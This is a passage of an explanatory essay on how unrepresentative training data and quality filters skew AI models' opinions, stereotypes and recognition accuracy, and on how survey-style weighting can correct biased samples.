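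| Alignment with | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (after human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The later model was further than the earlier one from all four groups, but it had moved less far from rich people and liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, often the most common answer among liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than any large group of real Democrats would give him.

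The people who give feedback are also a sample. OpenAI's description of the raters for one set of models suggests that most were young and had degrees, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues note that the raters for OpenAI's commercial models may have been different. Either way, both the scraped text and the raters influence a chatbot's answers, so the answers alone can't show which one caused a slant. Base models are better evidence about the scraped text.

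Larger base models did no better. OpenAI's small base model, ada, scored higher than the far larger davinci with every income and ideological group. But this compares model sizes and doesn't test the effect of more training data.

### Whether the answers mean anything

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, object that these probabilities may not reflect opinions at all. They gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey, including ones about a person's sex and whether they had given birth in the past year. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled "A". Reversing the order of the sexes could make the same model seem to represent a mostly female population or a mostly male one.

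When the team averaged over every order of the answer options, the base models' choices were spread nearly evenly across the options, whatever the models' size or training data. The Americans in the survey were split almost evenly by sex and very unevenly by whether they had recently given birth, but the models' answers hardly reflected this difference. This suggests a mundane explanation for findings about which groups models resemble: a model that answers evenly will look most like whichever group's opinions are most evenly spread.

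Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the answers and found that their results held. This does not refute the objection, because a model that spreads its guesses evenly gives the same result in any order. I would therefore put little weight on the finding that base models resemble people on lower incomes. The change after human feedback is harder to dismiss, because text-davinci-003's answers were far from evenly spread.

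A researcher can ask a model to state percentages in words instead of reading its token probabilities, but the two methods can give different most likely answers for the same group and question. *Speak vs. Know*, a 2026 paper, measures how often this happens.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoided the letters. They had three base models and their post-trained versions answer 59 Pew questions about the economy in their own words, as if in an interview. Another model then sorted the replies into Pew's four answers. Separately, they asked each tested model to estimate how the public had answered. The table converts their average distances to the alignment scale above, on which guessing evenly among the answers scores 0.81.

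| Model | Replying as a participant: base | Replying as a participant: post-trained | Estimating the answers: base | Estimating the answers: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The base models' replies were somewhat closer to the public's than an even spread across the answer choices would be, so they contained a little information about public opinion. On a measure that ignores the order of the answers, the replies were closer than an even spread in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

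Post-training made the replies worse in all three pairs but improved most of the estimates. A post-trained model can apparently estimate that opinion is divided and still give nearly the same reply every time. When the prompts named a group, such as Democrats or Protestants, the base models showed differences between groups about 70% as large as the real ones, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

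The larger Olmo base model was better at estimating than the smaller one, but no better at replying like the public. The two models again differ mainly in scale.

### Opinion in other countries

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They asked models to state percentages, so the scores reflect the models' estimates of public opinion more than their own answers. DeepSeek-R1 was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and much further from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Although it is a Chinese model, it was not especially close to China. A review in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar results for five GPT models, whose values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European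 countries even when the prompt named another culture.

The web has more English and Spanish text than Burmese or Arabic, which may explain some of the differences in DeepSeek-R1's scores between countries. But the model also scored surprisingly well for Mongolia and Slovakia, which supply little of the web, perhaps partly because their opinions are near the world average. Liu and colleagues found that averaging the human answers from all the countries matched Mongolia, Slovakia and Chile more closely than DeepSeek-R1 did. Judged against that average, the model did about as well as expected for the United States, better for some other rich countries, and worse for most of the rest.

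### Whether newer models come closer

OpenAI's successive models improved on this test. The table shows their alignment with Germany and China for questions in English. The prompt named no country in the upper rows, and in the lower rows it included an instruction to answer as someone from Germany or China.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, no country named | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.883 |
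| China, no country named | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.835 |
| *Gap* | *0.018* | *0.032* | *0.048* |
| Germany, country named | 0.819 | 0.874 | 0.913 |
| China, country named | 0.785 | 0.825 | 0.895 |
| *Gap* | *0.035* | *0.049* | *0.018* |

Each generation was closer to both Germany and China than the last. But when the prompt named no country, the gap between the two grew with each generation, and only GPT-5 narrowed it when told which country to represent. This is roughly what we would expect if newer models know more about China but still default to Western opinion when the prompt doesn't specify a country. The comparison covers only two countries, and OpenAI changed more than the amount of data between generations, so we can't tell from this pattern what caused the improvement.

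Newer models do not always match human survey results better. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive releases of Meta's Llama, all with 70 billion parameters. The two older releases matched the sign of the human result for 13 of 14 pairs of survey measures, and the newest matched it for 10. Fourteen pairs are too few to rank the releases, but the result is a reason not to assume that an update helps.

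A model can also match a country's average while misrepresenting the groups within it. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, split World Values Survey respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, age, sex, education and other traits, then checked whether the groups that differed most in the survey also differed most in the models' answers. They tested eight models, some in several versions, on four questions. The typical accuracy score was about 0.83, on a scale much like Santurkar's, but the typical correlation between the real and simulated patterns of differences was only about 0.06. Some models produced as much variation between groups as the survey showed, but in the wrong groups.

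Grief-Albert and colleagues found much higher correlations, between 0.61 and 0.75 for base models. Their groups included Democrats, Republicans and the very conservative, whose economic opinions are easy to tell apart. The training data may contain far more text about how conservatives differ from liberals than about how employed widows differ from retired ones.

Newer models can still give extremely uniform answers. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answered five Pew questions as a range of invented Americans. On three of the questions, 97–100% of the invented Americans gave the same answer. An earlier paper, *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), found that models overstate how common the main opinion is within a group, and that larger models did not seem to solve the problem. Post-training is at least part of the reason for this uniformity,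 which does not reflect the wide range of opinion on the web.

### Comparing the answers with the training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked directly at the text models learned from. They sampled the datasets behind three families of openly documented models and used other language models to label each document's politics. Only about 5% of the documents in the main training sets had a clear political leaning.

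| Main training dataset | Size | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.45 terabytes | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | 1.68 terabytes | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | 4.05 terabytes | 1.77 |

The larger datasets were less lopsided, but filtering could account for the difference as easily as size, since these are three different collections and the team describes The Pile and RefinedWeb as the least curated. The imbalance is probably real. When the team checked the software's labels against human ones, the software missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios would be higher.

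The team then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting guides. To deal with the problem of wording, they put each statement in six forms, combined these with 12 sets of instructions, and drew 30 answers for each combination, or 2,160 in all. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions closely followed those in their training text, with an average correlation of 0.88. For the Olmo 3 base model it was already above 0.9, before any post-training. (For the model trained on The Pile it was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, because so many of the answers were unusable.)

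The post-training data was even more lopsided, with 4.5 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Training on it strengthened the model's positions but did not reverse them. Human feedback and similar training can therefore exaggerate a slant the scraped text already had, at least in this model family. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) also compared models with their training text, on 32 questions about US Supreme Court cases. According to Ceron and colleagues, it too found a strong correlation between the two, but no significant correlation with post-training data.

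The result covers only eight issues, and a correlation doesn't prove that the training text caused the answers, but it fits the theory that models learn the balance of views in their training text.

### Stereotypes in ambiguous questions

Tests for stereotypes often leave out the information needed for a fair answer. The best-known early result comes from BIG-bench, a large set of tests for language models published in 2022. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that larger models showed more bias about gender, religion, race and nationality when the context was ambiguous. For example, a test can compare how readily a model accepts that a boy or a girl "will grow up to be a good doctor", when nothing in the sentence favours either answer. BIG-bench varied the size of the models, and the bias could shrink with size when the context made the answer clear.

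A newer test gives similar results for Spanish and Catalan. Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues (2025), in *EsBBQ and CaBBQ*, wrote 27,320 questions in each language, based on stereotypes that are common in Spain. A typical question mentions a man and a woman and asks which of them is bad at maths, without giving any clue. The right answer is that one can't tell. The score is

bias = (stereotyped answers − answers against the stereotype) / all ambiguous questions.

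If a model gives 30 stereotyped answers and 20 of the opposite kind to 100 questions, its score is 0.1.

Bias generally rose with model size, more clearly in base models than in post-trained ones. Part of the rise may reflect better reading ability rather than stronger stereotypes. The smallest models also did badly when the text stated the answer, so they may not have read well enough to apply a stereotype.

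Salamandra, a family of models trained mainly on Spanish and Catalan, included the most accurate model when the text gave the answer and the most biased model when it did not. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues suggest that Salamandra learned Spanish stereotypes along with the language. If so, collecting more text from an underrepresented place can make a model better at the language and more prejudiced in it. But Salamandra differs from the other models in many ways, so its training text may not explain the result.

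### Wikipedia or the web

In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, in four sizes from 11 million to 110 million parameters. They trained each size on English Wikipedia, on Common Crawl text and on both together. They trained all 12 models for 8,000 steps, so the study varied model size and text source but not the volume of training text.

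The training data determined which bias grew with model size. Among models trained on Wikipedia, the larger ones linked occupations slightly more strongly with one gender. Among those trained on Common Crawl, this link seemed to weaken with size, but the larger models completed sentences about groups such as Muslims or elderly people with more negative words. The datasets themselves differed in the same ways. Common Crawl was more negative about most of the groups, while Wikipedia used male pronouns more often around words like "professor".

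The closest test of data volume came from checking the models every 900 training steps. During training, negative completions became more common in most of the Common Crawl models but stayed low and steady in the Wikipedia models. As with Pythia, though, the later versions had been trained for longer as well as on more data.

The team then trained the models to detect toxic comments. Larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences, regardless of the text they were first trained on. Models of every size still wrongly flagged harmless sentences containing words such as "gay", probably because of the examples used in the second round of training. A user could have learned little about Wikipedia or the web from the finished detector.

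### Prejudice against a dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of two biases moving in opposite directions. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked what each writer was like, without mentioning race. In one pair, both writers were happy to wake from a bad dream, one because "they be feelin too real" and the other because "they feel too real".

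The models linked the dialect with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and their choices resembled the stereotypes white Americans reported in 1933 more than those reported in later surveys. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a short text, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of the others. The same models were much more positive when asked directly about African Americans.

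Larger models were better at predicting text in the dialect and less prejudiced when a prompt mentioned race, but more prejudiced against the dialect itself. Performance disparity and association bias therefore moved in opposite directions. Within three of the model families, the versions had the same design and training data and differed only in size, so the results are fairly good evidence about the effect of model size but no evidence about the effect of more training data.

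Human feedback also reduced only open prejudice. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average for words linked with African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. The average for words linked with the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not a significant change. Someone who tested only for open prejudice would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

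Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found the same pattern by asking 19 post-trained models, including GPT-5, from nine developers yes-or-no questions about matched texts. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in the dialect, by an average of 31 percentage points. When the test used names instead of dialect, all 19 slightly favoured applicants with typically Black names. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected for the form of discrimination that auditors check most often.

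Scraped text may explain some of the prejudice against the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. A larger dataset should help a model understand the dialect, but it would also contain more of the parodies that Hofmann and colleagues mention.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found a similar prejudice against Nigerian varieties of English in ten models from several parts of the world, and attributes it to training on web-scale text. This explanation is plausible, but the study had no comparison model trained on a smaller or different kind of collection.

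## What quality filters remove

Automatic filters often discard most of a web crawl before training. This second round of selection can skew a dataset even if the crawl was fair. A longer crawl doesn't undo the skew, because the new pages go through the same filter.

### Scoring captions against pictures

The usual filter for image-text pairs tests whether the caption fits the picture. The developer uses an existing vision-language model, typically OpenAI's CLIP, to convert each image and each caption into lists of numbers of the same length. Each pair's score is the cosine similarity of its two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. The developer then discards pairs that score below a chosen threshold. DataComp, a public competition to build better image-text datasets, used a threshold that keeps the top 30% of CommonPool, its collection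 of 12.8 billion pairs.

A low CLIP score can mean that the caption is a file name or an advertisement. It can also mean that CLIP has learned too little about the object in the picture or the language of the caption. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so an accurate caption in Bengali may score as badly as a file name.

Suppose a crawl finds 10 million pictures of kitchens in rich countries and 100,000 of a kind of kitchen that CLIP recognises less well. If the filter keeps 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, 4 million and 20,000 pictures remain, so the ratio between them rises from 100 to 200. Scraping ten times as much would leave 40 million and 200,000. The rarer kitchen would then have twice as many pictures as it had before filtering, but the ratio would still be 200. More scraping can therefore replace the examples a filter removes, but it can't restore the group's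 share. If accuracy rises by 8 points with every tenfold increase in examples, as in the earlier illustration, doubling the ratio adds 2.4 points to the accuracy gap between the two kitchens at every dataset size.

The filter may also get stricter as the crawl grows. A developer with the budget to train on a billion pairs keeps one in ten from a crawl of 10 billion, but only one in a hundred from a crawl of 100 billion.

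### Whose pictures pass

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied the DataComp filter to a small version of CommonPool with 12.8 million pairs and compared the pass rates of different groups. The dataset doesn't record who is in the pictures, so they inferred this from captions, faces and web addresses.

In a sample of 100,000 pictures, Amazon's face-recognition software found about 11,000 with exactly one face. Male-looking faces outnumbered female-looking ones by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Pictures of male-looking faces were therefore about 1.15 times as likely to pass the filter, slightly less than the 1.2 for tram supporters. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the group that was already smaller lost a larger share of its pictures.

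Not every group fits that pattern. The team used CLIP to group faces by their resemblance to photographs of people who had stated their race. About two-thirds of the faces were in the white group, but faces in the Black group passed most often and those in the Asian group least often. Among children and teenagers, girls' pictures were more common than boys' and more likely to pass. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions that mentioned other identities.

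The differences between languages were larger. English accounted for 36% of the captions, and 48% of the English captions passed. Only 30% of all pairs passed, so the rate for other languages must have been about 20%, and English must have risen to about 57% of the dataset. Among the other languages, Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates. Web addresses from non-Western countries also had low pass rates, but the gap shrank when the team looked only at English captions, so language explains much of it.

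These results don't prove that CLIP is biased against the groups that lost more pictures. Some websites have better captions than others, and even a perfect test of captions would keep more pictures from those sites. Stock-photo agencies, which need accurate captions to sell their pictures, had the highest pass rates. But the filtered dataset is less representative whatever the reason.

### Keeping only English captions

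Many developers also discard every caption that isn't in English. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this by training the same vision-language model on English image-caption pairs only, on pairs in all languages, and on pairs in all languages with the captions machine-translated into English. They trained each version three times, each time on 10 billion examples, including repeats.

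| Accuracy | English only | All languages | All, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Dollar Street household objects | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Which country a GeoDE photograph is from | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |

The English-only model was best on ImageNet and worst on everything else in the table. It mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, while the model trained on all languages identified it correctly. A developer who tested only on ImageNet would have concluded that the language filter improved the model with no downside.

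On Dollar Street, the English-only model correctly identified 29.9% of the objects from the poorest homes and 62.4% of those from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With the translated data, the gap was 27.4 points. In the 100-billion-pair experiment, a hundredfold increase in data from the same mix barely changed the income gap for the two larger models. The models differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the choice of data matters more here than the amount.

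Removing the language filter accounts for only part of this improvement. Without translation, overall accuracy on Dollar Street was about the same as with English data, probably because the test uses English labels and a multilingual model is trained on less English. Translation let the model learn from foreign images without also having to learn the languages. The change also lowered accuracy for homes in North America and Europe.

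Pouget and colleagues then repeated the comparison after a similarity filter had removed about 60% of the data. They had trained this filter on pairs from around the world to score foreign captions more fairly than CLIP does. The English-only model still did better on the Western tests and worse on the others, so a fairer similarity filter does not make up for a language filter.

A proposed compromise is to train on the translated global data first and finish with English. A model that spent the last sixth of its training on English pairs scored 70.3% on ImageNet, practically the same as the English-only model, and 45.9% on landmarks, about two points better. That two-point gain is only a little over a third of the landmark improvement that the translated global data had brought.

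### Three datasets of the same size

An English-only dataset is also smaller, so part of its disadvantage could come from having fewer distinct examples. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in the filtering part of their 100-billion-pair study by making three datasets of 5 billion English pairs each. One was a random sample, one contained pairs that CLIP scored highly, and one contained pairs chosen by a classifier that the team had trained on its own web data to recognise matching captions. They trained a model of the same size on each dataset, for 30 billion examples.

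| | Random | CLIP filter | Classifier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, Western tests | 76.8% | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Average accuracy, cultural tests | 50.5% | 45.0% | 38.2% |
| Landmarks around the world | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Dollar Street household objects | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Dollar Street locations | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |

The CLIP filter raised scores by about one point on the Western tests but lowered them by more than five on the cultural ones. The classifier lowered cultural scores by more than twelve points and didn't improve the Western ones. Since all three datasets are the same size and in English, the loss must come from which pairs the filters chose. The classifier nearly halved the model's accuracy on landmarks, yet it gave the best results for household objects.

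Filtering looked much better early in training. After the first billion examples, the CLIP filter led the random sample by 3.4 points on Western tests, and the classifier led it by 2.2. By 30 billion, the CLIP filter's lead had shrunk to 1.1 points and the classifier's had disappeared. Over the same period, the CLIP filter's deficit on cultural tests grew from 0.8 points to 5.5. Filtered data seems to let a model learn common things sooner, which is useful to a developer with little computing power. With longer training, a model can learn the same things from noisier data, and it has more to gain from the unusual examples that the filter would have removed.

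With the CLIP filter, the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes on Dollar Street narrowed slightly, from 32.7 points to 30.1, because accuracy fell by 3.4 points for the richest homes and only 0.8 for the poorest.

### Scoring text by its resemblance to favoured sources

Text has no picture to check against, so developers compare it with writing they already consider good. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from its published description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They sampled three favoured sources: Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these samples from an equal amount of random Common Crawl text by their words and short phrases. The classifier gives the probability that a new page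 came from the favoured group, and a developer can use this score to decide which pages to keep.

The replica filter was about 92% accurate at distinguishing text from the favoured sources from the "low quality" examples. But those examples were random web pages, good and bad, so the classifier had learned to measure resemblance to the favoured sources. Those sources are also biased. Wikipedia has few rural editors, for example, and about 71% of Reddit's users in 2016 were men.

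To find out whose writing scores well, the team collected 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools to census data. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from richer, more urban or better-educated areas. Each effect was modest after controlling for the others. A school's average score was one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher.

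The effects add up, however. The estimates put a school in an entirely urban county about 12 points ahead of one in an entirely rural county if the urban school has four times as many pupils, houses there cost four times as much, and 60% of adults have degrees instead of 20%. Together, these factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural schools still outscore urban ones.

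An article's subject affected its score more than its origin did. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. A pupil who writes about food in the first person is therefore at a disadvantage at any school.

The classifier's scores had little to do with other measures of quality. It rated articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets about equally. For essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted its score far better than the examiners' marks did.

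Gururangan and colleagues studied only schools that used one website template, and they measured the filter's scores rather than the behaviour of a model trained on the surviving text. Their results show how a filter can unintentionally favour some writers, but not how much this changes a model's answers.

### Newer text filters

Developers have since changed the examples of good writing more than the method. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the general method, in which developers pick a high-quality collection, train a classifier to recognise text like it, and keep a chosen percentage of the crawl, taking the highest-scoring text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examines a version in which a large language model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A smaller model then learns to imitate the ratings and scores the remaining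 pages.

Developers use the small model to save money. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which presents a family of language models for phones and similar devices, estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens takes about 6,000 hours on graphics processors with a classifier based on a language model, and under 1,000 hours on one server with 80 ordinary processors with a simpler classifier. The team's examples of good text included educational materials, curated web pages and textbook-style passages written by a language model, so the filter's standard for good writing comes partly from earlier models. A local forum may score badly because it doesn't read like a lesson, even if it is the only place where people write in their dialect.

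*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that filtering often removes minority dialects and languages with little text online. One cause is that, before judging quality, developers sort pages by language with software that makes more mistakes on these dialects and languages. A page can be dropped because the software mistook its language. Lists of forbidden words have a similar effect. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the list used for C4 removed a disproportionate amount of African American English.

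Different filters also skew a dataset in different directions. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared harm filters, which are meant to remove harmful text, with quality filters, which are meant to keep good text, by counting the mentions of men and women from Western and formerly colonised countries that each removed. The harm filters removed mentions of women most, and in four cases out of five, mentions of Western women were reduced the most. The quality filters had more effect on mentions of men. A developer therefore can't assume that the skews from several filters will cancel out or all favour the same group.

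Most of this research counts what the filters remove. There is much less evidence on how training on filtered text changes a language model's social biases.

### Removing explicit pictures

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, published in 2022, compares models trained with and without a filter that removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of its image generator. OpenAI trained classifiers to spot such pictures and set them to miss as few as possible, which meant accepting many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the pictures they removed were false alarms.

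The company then trained two versions of an earlier image generator with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit and violent imagery, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, while the filtered model generated almost only men.

To look for the cause, OpenAI counted words in the captions. Filtering had made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent, which raised the ratio of men to women by about 9%. The company suggested that the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased as well. A change of 9% seems too small to explain the pictures of chief executives by itself. The filter may have changed some kinds of picture much more than the average, or the generator may have exaggerated a small imbalance. The company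 gave no counts for the "ceo" pictures, so the word frequencies are the firmer evidence. (It later gave the remaining pictures different weights to correct the imbalance.)

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and used narrower ones for the worst categories, such as graphic sexual images. This enlarged the dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women, but the added pictures were ones that an earlier filter had removed disproportionately from that group. By default, the new model still tended to draw people who looked white, young and female.

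### Why filtering can also reduce bias

There is also good evidence for filters. Unfiltered web data contains more abuse, which a model can learn to reproduce. In the comparison of 194 published models, some filtered datasets gave better worst-group accuracy than unfiltered ones. Wang and colleagues also found that the CLIP filter reduced representation bias. When the model was trained on random English pairs, its choice between "male" and "female" for unrelated photographs was 31 points from an even split, compared with 14 points when it was trained on CLIP-filtered pairs. The figure for filtered pairs varied between 11 and 27 points during training but was always below the figure for random pairs.

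This result is compatible with the finding that the same kind of filter removes more pictures of women. That finding came from counting faces in the data, while this one came from testing which word a model attaches to a photograph of, say, a goldfish, which depends on how captions use words for men and women. A filter can change that usage in a different direction from the number of faces. The classifier filter made the imbalance slightly worse, at 36 points.

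The accuracy results are compatible for a similar reason. Tests of worst-group accuracy measure whether a model recognises common things in misleading settings, such as a city car on a country road. Plenty of pictures of cars remain after any filter, and captions that match their pictures can help a model learn to rely on the car instead of the road. The cultural tests cover things that are rare online, like a particular tower in Tehran. If the filter has discarded most pictures of the tower, a model can't learn to recognise it from clean captions, so the same filter can lower this score while improving the other.

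Concern about abusive content is a reason to remove that content, but ranking data by quality is a different task. *What Are They Filtering Out?* found that quality filters left most of the toxic text in place. Filters for explicit material also miss some of it. CommonPool had already been through one, yet Hong and colleagues estimate that about 130 million of its 12.8 billion pairs came from websites classed as pornographic, violent or extremist. About a quarter of those pairs would also pass the similarity filter, compared with 30% of the whole collection. The similarity filter therefore provides very little protection against abuse, and it removes foreign captions and landmarks.

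## Correcting the sample by weighting, rebalancing and targeted collection

Pollsters have corrected unrepresentative samples for decades by counting some answers more than others, and developers can weight training data in much the same way. Weighting did little to correct the *Literary Digest* poll because the magazine knew only how its readers had voted in the previous election. It can correct far more when pollsters know more about each person, as a 2012 poll of video game players showed.

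### Forecasting an election from Xbox users

For the last 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, a daily poll on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform was open to any user who found it. About 346,000 people answered. Men made up 93% of respondents but only 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of respondents but only 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for the Republican, Mitt Romney. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues adjusted the same answers statistically in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015). Their estimate for the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of Barack Obama's actual 52% share of the two-candidate vote.

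The basic correction is poststratification. The pollster divides the population into groups, estimates support within each group, and then averages the groups according to their size in the population instead of their size in the sample:

estimate = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × support in the group).

Suppose 45% of the men in the sample and 55% of the women support Obama. The sample is 93% men, so the raw average is 0.93 × 45 + 0.07 × 55, or 45.7%. The electorate is 47% men, so weighting by its shares gives 0.47 × 45 + 0.53 × 55, or 50.3%.

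Adjusting for sex alone would not be enough, because the men who answered were also unusually young. The team used eight traits: sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. Together these divide the electorate into 176,256 cells, with about two respondents per cell on average. Since most respondents were young men, many cells must have been empty or nearly empty, so simply averaging the answers in each cell would not work.

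The team therefore estimated the cells with a multilevel regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each trait:

log-odds of supporting Obama = baseline + state's past vote + sex + age + race + education + state + party + ideology + 2008 vote.

The eight traits have 74 categories between them, so the model estimates 74 adjustments instead of 176,256 averages. Its estimate for an elderly Hispanic woman in Nevada draws on everything it has learned about elderly people, Hispanic people, women and Nevadans, even if nobody in the sample was all four. "Multilevel" means that the model also pulls each adjustment towards zero unless there is enough data to support a large one. (The team fitted two such models, one for whether a person supported either main candidate and one for which.)

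The last step needs the true size of every cell. The team took these sizes from the 2008 exit polls, which interviewed 101,638 voters. They could not use the government's main population survey because it doesn't ask about party. The large biased sample was therefore useful only when combined with a smaller, more representative one.

### What the size of the sample added

The Xbox poll's size did help. In *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues explain that each day's estimate used four days of answers, about 67,000 interviews on average. If the women in the sample answered as often as the men, roughly 4,700 of those interviews were with women. A poll of 1,000 people with the same imbalance would have included 70 women, too few to divide by age, state and party.

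With so many answers, the team could estimate support even in groups that rarely use an Xbox. It put Obama's support among women of 65 and over at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. Across the states and Washington, D.C., the median error was 1.8 points. But the correction came from the population shares, and without them, ten times as many answers from the same users would still have pointed to a Romney landslide.

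Gelman and colleagues also tried a simpler method called raking, which adjusts people's weights until the sample's totals for age, sex and other traits match the population's. Raking removed much of the error but seemed to overestimate Obama's support.

The result comes from a single election, and the team published its analysis afterwards. The estimates hardly changed once the model included five traits (sex, age, state, race and party), which is somewhat reassuring because it leaves less room for choosing a model that happens to fit. But party and past vote are unusually good predictors of how people vote. The Census Bureau's vaccine survey had no information on party, and its estimate was still 14 points too high after weighting.

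### The cost of unequal weights

Weighting makes an estimate noisier, because a few people end up speaking for many. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the size of the equally weighted sample that would be about as precise:

Kish's effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If 930 of 1,000 Xbox users in a sample are men, matching an electorate that is 47% male means giving each man a weight of 0.47/0.93, or 0.505, and each woman a weight of 0.53/0.07, or 7.57. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 4,250, so correcting for sex alone reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 1,000²/4,250, or 235.

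More data makes up for this loss. The same weights applied to all 346,000 respondents would leave an effective sample size of about 81,000. But Kish's measure shows only how much precision weighting loses. It leaves out selection bias, so it can't show whether the weighting corrected that bias.

### What weighting cannot correct

Rafei, Flannagan and colleagues set out two conditions for such corrections in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Big Data* (2021). First, every kind of person must have had some chance of entering the data. Second, the people who entered must not differ systematically, in whatever the researcher wants to measure, from people with the same recorded traits who didn't enter.

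The Census Bureau's vaccine survey probably failed the second condition. The Xbox poll would have failed it too if conservative young men who disliked Romney had ignored the questions.

The first condition fails when a group has no members in the data. A multilevel model will still produce an estimate for such a group, but only by assuming its members resemble similar people elsewhere. The council's model made that assumption about the district across the river and was badly wrong.

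### Joining a small random sample to a large biased one

A small random sample can supply the missing population shares. Rafei and colleagues used one, a national travel survey, to correct data from sensors in American cars. The sensors recorded details such as braking and top speed, but only for volunteers in six states, with extra recruitment of young and old drivers. The survey did not measure braking, but it recorded many of the same driver traits.

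The correction compares how often each type of driver appears in the two datasets:

chance of being in the large dataset = chance of being in the survey × (number in the large dataset / number in the survey).

Suppose the survey reached one in 10,000 women in their sixties who drive to work, and found 100 of them. If the sensor data includes 300, it covers about three in 10,000, so each of the 300 should stand for about 3,333 drivers. The researchers combined these weights with a second model that predicts the measurement directly from a driver's traits. The combined estimate is sound in large samples if either model is right, as long as the two conditions hold.

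If people in the small and large samples answered the same question, researchers can also combine their answers. Meng advises giving small, high-quality datasets far more weight than their size suggests. In the tram survey, the council has 11,000 answers from its website, which are as accurate as 121 random ones. It now also phones a random sample of 500 adults, all of whom answer. Counting every answer equally would give the website answers 96% of the weight, but the combination with the smallest mean squared error gives them 121/(121 + 500), or 19%.

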